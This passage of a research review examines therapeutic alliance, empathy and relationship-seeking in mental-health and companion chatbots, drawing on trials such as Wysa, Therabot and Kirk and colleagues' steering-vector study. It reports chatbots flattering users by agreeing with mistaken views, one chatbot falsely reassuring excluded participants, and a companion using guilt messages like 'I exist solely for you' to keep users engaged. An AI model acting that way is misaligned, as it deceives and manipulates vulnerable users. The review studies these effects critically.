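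### Asking users whether a program likes them

Researchers usually measure alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire designed for therapy clients. Its short form has twelve statements, four each on bond, goals and tasks, which clients rate from 1 to 5. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, adapted it by replacing "therapist" with "Wysa". They gave it to 1,205 new users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Six of the statements show the pattern of the answers:

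| Part of the alliance | Statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | "Wysa and I respect each other" | 4.40 |
| Bond | "I feel that Wysa appreciates me" | 3.95 |
| Bond | "I believe Wysa likes me" | 3.72 |
| Goals | "Wysa and I agree on what is important for me to work on" | 3.83 |
| Tasks | "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct" | 3.56 |
| Tasks | "I am clearer as to how I might be able to change" | 2.92 |

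Users agreed more readily that Wysa respected them than that they now knew how to change. The bond scores are harder to interpret than the others, because a user who thinks the app only has a friendly tone and a user who believes it is fond of them may both agree that Wysa likes them.

The users expressed both attitudes in their messages. One user told Wysa that it had no emotions, "yet you go out of your way to help others". Another called it "the only person that helps me".

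Company employees helped produce the best-known early results. In 2021, researchers from Woebot's maker reported an average bond score of 3.8 among about 36,000 users. A study of Wysa by four researchers, two of whom worked for the company, found an average of 3.98 within five days of installation. The Wysa researchers compared this with 4.00 in a study of outpatient therapy and 3.80 in a study of group therapy, and concluded that the bond was similar.

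The Wysa sample was highly selective, since fewer than 2% of the 67,215 new users the company invited ended up in the analysis. Users also gave their answers to Wysa in the chat, including whether they thought it liked them, so politeness alone could have raised the scores. Only 226 people answered again three days later, when the average had risen slightly but not significantly.

*Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, a review of 28 studies of digital therapy by Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, found no standard definition of an alliance with a chatbot. In one trial it describes, people rated their alliance with a chatbot 0.83 standard deviations higher than others rated theirs with self-help reading. If people can report an alliance with a book, a good score for a chatbot doesn't show that it has reproduced the relationship between a client and a therapist.

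### Feeling close and getting help

Generative chatbots get similar scores. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), about 300 people used Ash, a generative chatbot designed for mental health. After six weeks, their average alliance score was 3.96, and bond was again the highest-scoring part at 4.09.

Most of them did not go on to use Ash heavily. They sent an average of 82 messages a week during the six weeks, but from six months to a year the average was 14 and the median was zero, so a minority of users sent all the later messages. A study of emotional dependence would need to focus on those users, because the average alliance score gives no information about them.

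Several studies have tried to separate the emotional side of the relationship from its usefulness. Xu, Lee and colleagues followed 56 people for four weeks as they used both Wysa and Youper, another chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, a review of the study in the CHI 2026 map, reports that users' answers fell into two main groups, one about emotional support and one about help towards goals. Control over the conversation also contributed to the relationship. Trust and satisfaction seemed to follow from good support, whereas designers often assume that trust has to come first.

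Both chatbots had an informal style and no memory of earlier conversations, so the study couldn't show how people would react to a much less warm one. An earlier diary study suggests that reactions would vary. Xu reports in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* that 18 of 26 people formed at least a light bond with Woebot or Wysa over four weeks. Some wanted to lead the conversation, others wanted the chatbot to lead, and they expected different amounts of care from it.

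In Reddit posts about using AI for mental health, positive experiences are linked more to usefulness than to closeness. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analyses these posts and measures how closely each part of the alliance went with a positive view of the experience, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on tasks scored 0.93, agreement on goals 0.79 and bond only 0.12. The task score is so high that the two measures may be almost the same thing, since a person who writes that a chatbot did what they needed is already praising it, so the low score for bond is more informative. Poor alliances were also more common among people who used AI for companionship.

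By contrast, Health Tech World's *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot* (2025) reports that, in a study of 4,000 app users, those who felt emotionally close to the chatbot seemed to benefit most. Neither result settles the question, because people who benefit from an app have a reason to feel close to it.

### Do people get better?

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The Therabot group improved more, by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression and anxiety, so the average Therabot user did better than about four-fifths of the waiting list. Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking Barriers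 in Student Mental Health Care* that users also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as clients rate theirs with human therapists.

People on a waiting list know they are receiving no attention, so Therabot's measured advantage over the waiting list includes any benefit of regular contact and of expecting to improve. These benefits can be considerable. In the sham acupuncture trial, patients whose practitioner refused to converse with them were still more likely to find relief than patients on the waiting list.

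In a larger trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to twelve weeks of an AI chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The chatbot group finished 2.15 points better than the waiting-list group on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.99 points better on a 27-point depression scale. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

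The chatbot also beat group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. Its lead over the waiting list was almost exactly the same, so the group therapy evidently helped anxiety no more than waiting did. The result is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can match effective human treatment.

According to a press release on EurekAlert! (2026), Kai, the chatbot in this trial, alerts a 24-hour human support team when it detects acute distress or risk. Staff also monitored the Therabot conversations and intervened when necessary. The two most favourable trials therefore tested chatbots with human supervision, and their results may not hold for someone using a general-purpose chatbot without it.

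Other trials have been less encouraging. *Anna vs. Judith* compares two AI-guided smartphone treatments for social anxiety with a waiting list. One used cognitive behavioural therapy and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which explores unconscious conflicts and past relationships. Symptoms fell by 0.72 and 0.79 standard deviations in the two treatment groups, but also by 0.54 on the waiting list, and the differences at the end of treatment were not significant. A month later, the psychodynamic version had a significant advantage over the waiting list (d = 0.65), while the cognitive behavioural version's advantage (d = 0.51) was still not significant.

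Researchers in London tested Wysa with patients waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial had only 76 patients, and the researchers lost touch with 30 of them, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), people who used Ash for four weeks became more satisfied with their relationships and more active, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot were isolating them. But the study had no control group and measured each outcome with a single question, and the waiting-list group in the social anxiety trial shows how much people can improve without a chatbot.

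### Did alliance or empathic design predict improvement?

In the trial of Kai, students who reported a stronger alliance also improved more. The standardised coefficient was 0.58, much larger than the correlation of 0.28 in human therapy, but the two figures come from different kinds of analysis. The students also supplied both the alliance ratings and the symptom scores.

Students were randomly assigned to use Kai, but not to form a strong alliance with it, so their improvement could have come before the alliance, as in human therapy. Among Ash users, all four measures of engagement predicted a stronger alliance, but improvement in daily functioning was associated mainly with how consistently people used the chatbot. A person could therefore have long sessions with Ash and feel close to it without functioning any better.

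Whether empathic design helps is a separate question, because a developer can control the replies but not how users feel about them. A 2023 meta-analysis listed empathic response among the features that helped chatbots work, but it predates the trials of generative systems, and its method could support this claim only indirectly. Unless the original trials varied empathy, a reviewer has to compare different chatbots or rely on what users and researchers wrote about them. A chatbot with more empathic replies may also have better exercises or more motivated users.

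Huang, Li and colleagues' newer meta-analysis, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants, not including Therabot. On average, depression improved by 0.46 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one, but the interval ran from −0.10 to 1.02, which is compatible with no benefit. The average fell to 0.13 when they adjusted for small unfavourable studies that might be missing, which shows how much such comparisons depend on judgement. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

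Huang and colleagues' analysis gives a 2017 trial of Woebot an effect of 3.30 standard deviations, which looks wrong because it is far larger than ordinary treatments for depression achieve. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* gives an effect of 0.44 for what appears to be the same trial, a two-week comparison with a self-help e-book. Someone may have mistaken a standard error for a standard deviation. With about 28 people in each group, that mistake would inflate the effect roughly fivefold and account for most of the gap. When Huang and colleagues left the trial out, the average still favoured chatbots and the remaining results were more consistent.

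To study empathy, two of the reviewers scored each chatbot's "emotional responsiveness" from 1 to 5. They worked from the published descriptions, so a chatbot could score well because its designers had described it as empathic. They then compared high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots:

| Outcome, compared with each trial's control group | More responsive chatbots | Less responsive chatbots |
|---|---|---|
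| Improvement in depression (d) | 0.63 (0.19 to 1.07) | 0.42 (0.09 to 0.76) |
| Odds of completing the study | 3.03 times (1.45 to 6.36) | 0.87 times (0.53 to 1.44) |

The intervals for depression overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The suspicious Woebot figure further complicates the comparison. It must be in the less responsive group, because the other group's results are too consistent to include it, and correcting it would widen the gap in favour of responsive chatbots.

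The difference in completion is clearer. People tended to stay in the study when the chatbot seemed more emotionally responsive. That is useful if the treatment works, but a completion rate can't show whether people stayed for the treatment or for the empathic replies themselves.

Huang and colleagues also cite a 2022 trial of a chatbot called XiaoE as evidence that emotional awareness predicted better outcomes. However, the statistic they quote looks like a test for any difference among the trial's three groups. Such a test could show that the groups fared differently, but not that empathy was the reason.

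None of these treatment trials compared versions of one chatbot that differed only in how empathically they responded. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did compare two chatbots in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to a group that only completed questionnaires. But the two chatbots differ in many ways besides empathy.

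### Why readers prefer replies written by AI

Much of the optimism about AI empathy comes from studies in which people read replies and rate them. Quartz describes a 2023 study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 questions on Reddit. They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. In a 2025 study of couple therapy, 830 people couldn't reliably distinguish ChatGPT's replies from those of 13 therapists, and they rated ChatGPT's higher for warmth and connection.

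The preference is consistent across two reviews cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). In one, all 19 effects favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. In the other, 13 of 15 studies favoured AI.

Length probably contributed to the 2023 result but doesn't fully explain it. Quartz attributes the result to length because the physicians wrote a median of 52 words and ChatGPT wrote 211. But Gueorguieva and colleagues asked people with a background in psychology to answer 101 posts from people seeking support, and the respondents' replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, an OpenAI model from before 2025. Readers still rated the model higher for empathy, at 4.18 compared with 3.71 for the respondents. Another older model, Llama 3.1, scored 4.14 with only 147 words.

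Gueorguieva and colleagues think the models have learned a formula that people like. They divided the replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and self-disclosure, and looked at the order in which these appeared. A typical AI reply, which may open with sympathy, paraphrases the problem and validates the feeling, then alternates between advice or information and further reassurance. This template matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies in their first study and 40% of the human ones. In a second study, which used newer models and took its human replies from popular Reddit comments, the template matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the human ones.

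The warm reply to the woman whose sister has gone silent also begins with a paraphrase and a validation, then asks what she would like to happen. In the first study, only 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, contained a question meant to understand the person better. The models had little reason to ask, since they were writing a single reply of limited length. Even so, the readers rewarded replies that seldom invited the person to correct a misunderstanding, the step that conversation analysts regard as completing an empathic exchange.

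Repetition may matter too, because readers who see the formula in a few replies may find it thoughtful, but someone who confides in a chatbot every evening will see it repeatedly.

### What an "AI" label changes

Readers feel less empathy in a reply when they believe an AI wrote it, whether or not one did. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several experiments with this result. For example, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants and told them that AI-generated replies came from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The gap was largest for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

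Studies that hide who wrote a reply therefore probably overstate how much empathy users feel from a chatbot, because most users know that they are talking to a program. The reminders that New York and California require, which tell users that the system is a machine, could also make a reply feel less empathic even if its wording stays the same. The effect may be small for users who already know this, and these experiments don't show whether repeating the reminder three hours into a conversation has any effect.

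If the label matters most for expressions of shared feeling, a developer might lose little by removing those expressions. "That breaks my heart" depends on the reader believing that the writer has feelings, so who wrote it matters much more than it does for "It makes sense that you can't sleep."

### From a reader's rating to a user's recovery

An observer who rates a reply can judge whether it sounds kind, but not whether it is right about the sister's silence, and doesn't have to live with the consequences of the advice. The outcomes that matter for the woman come later, such as whether she sleeps, what she writes to her sister and whether she talks to a friend.

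Observers' ratings predict outcome in psychotherapy, but these observers usually hear a therapist respond to a real client, and they can notice when the client objects and the therapist adjusts. A reader who has only one written reply can't see any of this.

The preference for AI replies implies only a small benefit, even if we generously assume that readers' ratings captured exactly the empathy that helps therapy clients, that the correlation of 0.28 was entirely causal, and that scores varied equally widely in both settings. An advantage of 0.54 standard deviations in empathy would then improve outcomes by 0.28 × 0.54, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The average person who received the AI replies would do better than about 56% of those who received the human ones.

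The true figure could be lower, or even negative, if readers rate replies higher partly for agreeing with the user. Quartz suggests that some of the apparent warmth in these studies is just the chatbot taking the user's side. A stranger might well rate the relationship-seeking reply about the sister highly for that reason.

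## Randomised experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth

It takes a randomised experiment to find out how warmth affects someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a month, because that effect can't be measured from ratings of single replies. The largest such experiment is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran two trials with 3,534 British adults and varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with them.

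### Five settings of one chatbot

Experimenters can make a chatbot warmer or cooler with a written instruction, but users can talk the chatbot out of following it. The researchers simulated users who interrupted conversations with requests such as "act more like a tool". Models whose style came from a written instruction drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. In a trial, such drift would amount to participants moving themselves from one group to the other.

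The team used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. To find the right one, the team assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During a conversation, the chosen layer passes on:

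activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ is the dose, which the trials set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the chatbot was unmodified. At −1 it was cold and formal. At 1 it joked, professed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences, disclosed more and more about itself and seemed personally invested in the user. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its style, the style shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

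Before the trials, 297 people rated conversations on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend". Their ratings rose steadily with the dose, while the replies stayed about equally coherent. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so a typical chatbot that year was somewhat relationship-seeking.

### A month of conversations, or one

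In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. In the second trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

The study randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings and to a type of conversation. Half discussed emotional and personal matters such as health, careers and relationships. The other half debated British government policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. The study also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes.

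People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker than comparisons within each trial. Most of the main results compare the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to get more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes long after the pleasure has gone. Kirk and colleagues suspected that relationship-seeking chatbots might cause a milder version of this split between wanting and liking.

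To measure liking, they asked participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about separation distress, where participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell for the relationship-seeking chatbot and rose for the other, each by a little under a fifth of a point per session. People never found the relationship-seeking chatbot more helpful.

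A developer who tests two styles in a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much users will prefer the friendlier one a month later. This also weakens the common objection that people won't put up with cooler chatbots.

Over the same month, relationship-seeking increased every sign of attachment that participants reported in their questionnaires:

| What participants reported (0 to 100) | Difference, relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
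|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Relying on it for advice, information or help with problems | +2.7 |
| Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
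| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

The last three rows concern anthropomorphism and include the largest effect in the table. Four weeks of short conversations measurably shifted participants' views, though most still thought of the chatbot as a tool and doubted that AI is conscious. A single session didn't change their belief about whether AI is really conscious or their intention to seek AI companionship.

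Participants' sadness at parting from the chatbot at the end of the week rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking chatbot. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Liking for the relationship-seeking chatbot fell as this sadness grew, which is the divergence the researchers were looking for.

An innocent explanation is that the novelty wears off as the attachment deepens, as it does in a good friendship. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening friendship should also make people feel better understood, whereas this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week across all the groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking chatbot. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the extra decline was small and, going by the published slopes, users of the relationship-seeking chatbot would still have felt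 about nine points better understood in the last week than users of the colder one.

### The strongest dose was not the most attaching

Engagement, attachment, the view of the chatbot as a friend and the demand for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood may put people off.

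The effect of a restriction therefore depends on where the chatbot starts. Making a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot less warm should reduce attachment. But removing only the most implausible claims from an overbearing companion at a dose of 1 might bring it near 0.5, where users became most attached. The median 2025 model was not far below 0.5.

People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A rule against emotional conversation would presumably remove this gap, but a rule about tone would not.

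A high reliance score is not necessarily bad, because participants scored higher if they had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, as well as if they wished they could talk to it about a problem between sessions. A conversation about a difficult job is more likely to produce usable advice than a debate about government policy, so some of the gap may exist only because people received advice they could use.

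### No detectable effect on health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking changed the emotional health score by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and the social health score by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

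These intervals are narrow enough that the trial would probably have shown an effect if a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had improved or damaged the average participant's emotional health by even a tenth of a standard deviation. So the results don't support the claim that a colder chatbot protects most people's mental health over a month, or that a friendlier one improves it.

The friendlier chatbot improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder one did, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

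People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. These conversations may not have done any damage, because the emotional group looked the same as people who had only one session, while the policy group looked better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional talk took up time participants could have spent on something better for them. The comparison with single-session participants is only suggestive, because it runs across the two trials.

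An average over about 2,000 people can't rule out severe harm to a few. Participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about ordinary users in short, supervised sessions. However, people in a suicidal or psychotic crisis face different risks, and a trial of this size would include very few of them.

### What "one more in 23" counts

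Averages can also hide different kinds of user. Kirk and colleagues therefore drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for sadness at parting, and sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23.0% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency. This pattern occurred in one more person in every 23 with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one (a number needed to harm of 23). It also occurred in one more person in every 23 with emotional talk than with political talk. With a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional talk together, it occurred in one more person in every 11 than with a relationship-avoiding chatbot and political talk.

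The combined figure is the relevant one for companion apps, which offer both. The pattern is much milder than emotional dependence, for which a risk of one in 11 within a month would be alarming. It depends only on the direction of the two lines, so it can include a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly, without any harm to their life.

The classification also makes the friendlier chatbot look worse for a reason that has little to do with craving. Users' liking for it started high and fell on average, while liking for the colder chatbot started low and rose. So more users of the friendlier chatbot would meet the "liking fell" half of the definition even if both chatbots had the same effect on sadness. Some of them probably still liked their chatbot more than the typical user of the colder one did.

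The statistical evidence is also much stronger for the combined result (p = 0.002) than for relationship-seeking alone (p = 0.025). The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. In an ordinary two-sided test, the p-value for relationship-seeking alone would be about 0.05, right at the usual threshold for significance.

### Saying goodbye to the coldest model

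The researchers also measured behaviour directly, without a questionnaire. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Participants were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session.

People said goodbye most often to the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, but also surprisingly often to the coldest one, so the frequency of goodbyes did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots overall.

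Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other four settings. The result is consistent with people feeling rebuffed when a friendly gesture gets a formal reply. It is the trial's clearest evidence against a very cold chatbot, but it does not count against milder coldness, because a dose of −0.5 did not produce the effect.

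Participants reported how the goodbye had affected their feelings towards the AI, and a person can think less of a chatbot without being upset. The percentages also cover only people who chose to say goodbye. If about 44% of the coldest group did, 15.8% of them is roughly 25 people.

Coming to like a chatbot less may be harmless for someone who isn't distressed, and a lawmaker worried about dependence might even welcome it. The same rebuff could matter far more to someone who has just disclosed something painful. Kirk and colleagues' result can't show how much more, because their participants were parting from a chatbot at the end of a paid study.

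### Warmth, claimed feelings and flattery in one dose

The trial's biggest limitation for the question of empathy is that its treatment changed several behaviours at once. For the woman whose sister has gone silent, raising the dose from −1 to 1 would move the chatbot roughly from the practical reply to the relationship-seeking one. The warm reply, which reflects her pain but claims no feelings, has no clear place on that scale, so we can't tell from the trial whether such a reply would have made people feel understood without also making them sad to leave.

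The manipulation also made the model more sycophantic, as it agreed with users' mistaken views much more often at higher doses. People may therefore have become attached partly because the chatbot took their side.

Participants came from the general population and did not have to be distressed. They were also paid to talk to a chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't detect the kind of dependence that keeps someone talking to it late into the night.

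The spring 2025 trial used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that was far smaller than the leading systems at the time. A more capable model that was just as friendly might show understanding more accurately or build a bond more skilfully.

### Voices and topics in the MIT and OpenAI trial

A second four-week trial let people use a chatbot as much as they liked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

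Neither the voice nor the topic significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. An engaging voice is a much weaker treatment than Kirk and colleagues' steering vector, because a chatbot can sound friendlier without claiming a bond. With about 327 people in each group, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.2 standard deviations or larger. The null result is therefore compatible with the modest effects on attachment that Kirk and colleagues found.

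People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The amount of use wasn't randomised, so this doesn't show that heavy use harms people. It does suggest that researchers looking for dependence should study heavy users, but Kirk and colleagues' fixed sessions prevented heavy use.

### Changing empathy and little else

A small study from Columbia University and Sony comes closest to isolating empathy. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and followed the same plan for each conversation. One was instructed not to be empathetic, and another kept the model's default behaviour. The third looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and responded to them the way health professionals do.

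All three coaches asked users how they had been and how they had felt during exercise, and offered relaxation exercises to anyone under stress. So even the least empathetic coach asked about people's feelings rather than refusing to engage with them, but it didn't express understanding of those feelings.

Thirteen people each tried the different versions of the coach over six weeks. They had trouble telling the versions apart, and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster. They also found the most empathetic coach more trustworthy than the unempathetic one.

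If these results hold up, people can benefit from empathy without noticing it, and asking users which chatbot they prefer is a poor way to decide how empathetic to make one. But with only 13 participants, a couple of unusually active people could account for the difference in steps. Li, Liang and colleagues also report that dropout was lowest among people who started with the empathetic version, but each group had only four or five people.

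The participants wanted to exercise more and weren't seeking help with distress. Being more willing to follow a chatbot's advice helps people only if the advice is sound.

### An exercise adviser called Laura

Researchers ran similar experiments long before large language models. In the early 2000s, a team at MIT built Laura, an animated exercise adviser that spoke with users for about ten minutes a day. Users answered mostly by choosing phrases from a menu. The researchers randomly assigned 101 adults to a friendly version of Laura, a businesslike version or a control group with no adviser.

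The friendly Laura made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy when someone felt unwell and referred back to earlier conversations. After a month, her users rated their bond with her at 4.64 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 4.33 given by users of the businesslike version. They did not agree with her more on goals or tasks. When the study ended, 69% of them chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", compared with 35% of the other group. Three of them pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

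Users of the warmer Laura didn't exercise any more than users of the businesslike Laura. The researchers suggested that a stronger bond may not be enough to change behaviour without agreement on goals and tasks. They also acknowledged that the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

Twenty years before Kirk and colleagues' trial, Laura, a much cruder program, had similarly increased users' attachment without measurably improving the outcome it was meant to improve. Empathy was also only one of about eight components of Laura's friendliness.

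### A chatbot for people who had just been left out

Another early experiment began by making people feel bad. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) had 128 people, mostly young women, write a profile for what appeared to be a social network, though the other users were scripts. Each participant received one "like", while the other profiles averaged four.

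Half the participants then talked about the experience with Rose, a chatbot with an animated face and a voice that responded to negative answers with sympathy, such as "I'm sorry that this happened to you". The other half answered the same questions on a form that gave replies such as "Thank you for your feedback". Afterwards, the people who had talked to Rose were in a better mood, averaging 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.45 for the form group. The standardised difference was 0.37, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.72, so the true effect could be negligible.

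The form had no face, voice or personality, so the experiment compared a sympathetic character with a questionnaire. de Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with a neutral chatbot. Rose was also strongly relationship-seeking. She opened by saying she liked people to think of her as having emotions, and that it felt better "to be seen as a living being".

Rose also reassured people, sometimes falsely. She told participants who had received few likes that the others had surely been distracted, but the other participants did not exist. This comforting explanation may have improved their mood more than the sympathy did. A chatbot that offered such an explanation in the case of the silent sister would be guessing about a real person.

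The effect was also immediate, and the hurt was mild. About a quarter of participants said they had not felt excluded at all, and most of the rest felt only slightly excluded. The researchers warned that a chatbot that temporarily satisfies the need for company could make lonely people less inclined to seek out others.

### A supportive chatbot or another student

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-term university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. The researchers drew on research into good relationships to make Sam as supportive as possible.

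Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot, Sam, did no better than a one-sentence journal entry, according to the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

De Freitas (2026) points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly face to face beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce you to other people. The trial didn't test a cooler version of Sam, so it can't show whether less support would have been better or worse.

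In earlier experiments by De Freitas and others, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching videos or keeping a journal. The relief came after each conversation and didn't build up over a week of daily use. One of the researchers behind the student trial similarly told 404 Media that people do feel better if you ask them straight after a chat. The need to renew that relief could itself bring people back to the chatbot.

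De Freitas also describes an experiment on a narrower form of relationship-seeking, in which a companion chatbot tries to stop the user from leaving with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages significantly increased how long people from the general population stayed engaged. A developer could forbid them without making any other reply less empathetic, and the evidence for doing so is stronger than the evidence for making chatbots less warm overall.

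### Trials with people in distress

Experiments that vary warmth have mostly recruited people who were not in distress, while trials with distressed people have varied other factors. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a past relationship. The researchers planned to recruit 220 adults in the United States and Britain. The control group only completed questionnaires. Distress fell in the chatbot group, and the improvement lasted beyond the day of the session.

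This is encouraging for someone in ordinary emotional pain, and one session gives dependence little time to develop. But the session combined conversation, attention and a technique for changing beliefs, so the benefit might have been the same with a less warm chatbot. The trial of Kai with distressed students has the same limitation.

*The Illusion of Empathy* describes a more relevant experiment, in which 149 people completed a mental-health screening using either an empathic chatbot based on GPT-4, an older model, or an ordinary form. As with Rose, the comparison changed both the empathy and the presence of a chatbot, but this time participants distrusted the chatbot. People who want a questionnaire scored may see no reason for a machine to sympathise with them.

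Researchers have to infer from healthier people how making the same chatbot warmer or cooler would affect people with depression or suicidal thoughts. That inference could underestimate the harm of either change, because distressed users may have fewer friends to turn to and so become attached more quickly, or they may be hurt more by a cold reply.

The table below sets out the main experiments. A dash marks an outcome with no comparable result.

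| Study | What the researchers varied | Participants | Duration | Mood | Attachment or dependence | Health or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking (five doses), topic and memory | 3,534 British adults | Four weeks for 2,028 people, one session for 1,506 | Small lift from relationship-seeking, shrinking over time | Separation distress +6.0 and reliance +2.7 after four weeks | No detectable effect of relationship-seeking |
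| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and topic | 981 people | Four weeks | – | No significant effect | No significant effect on loneliness |
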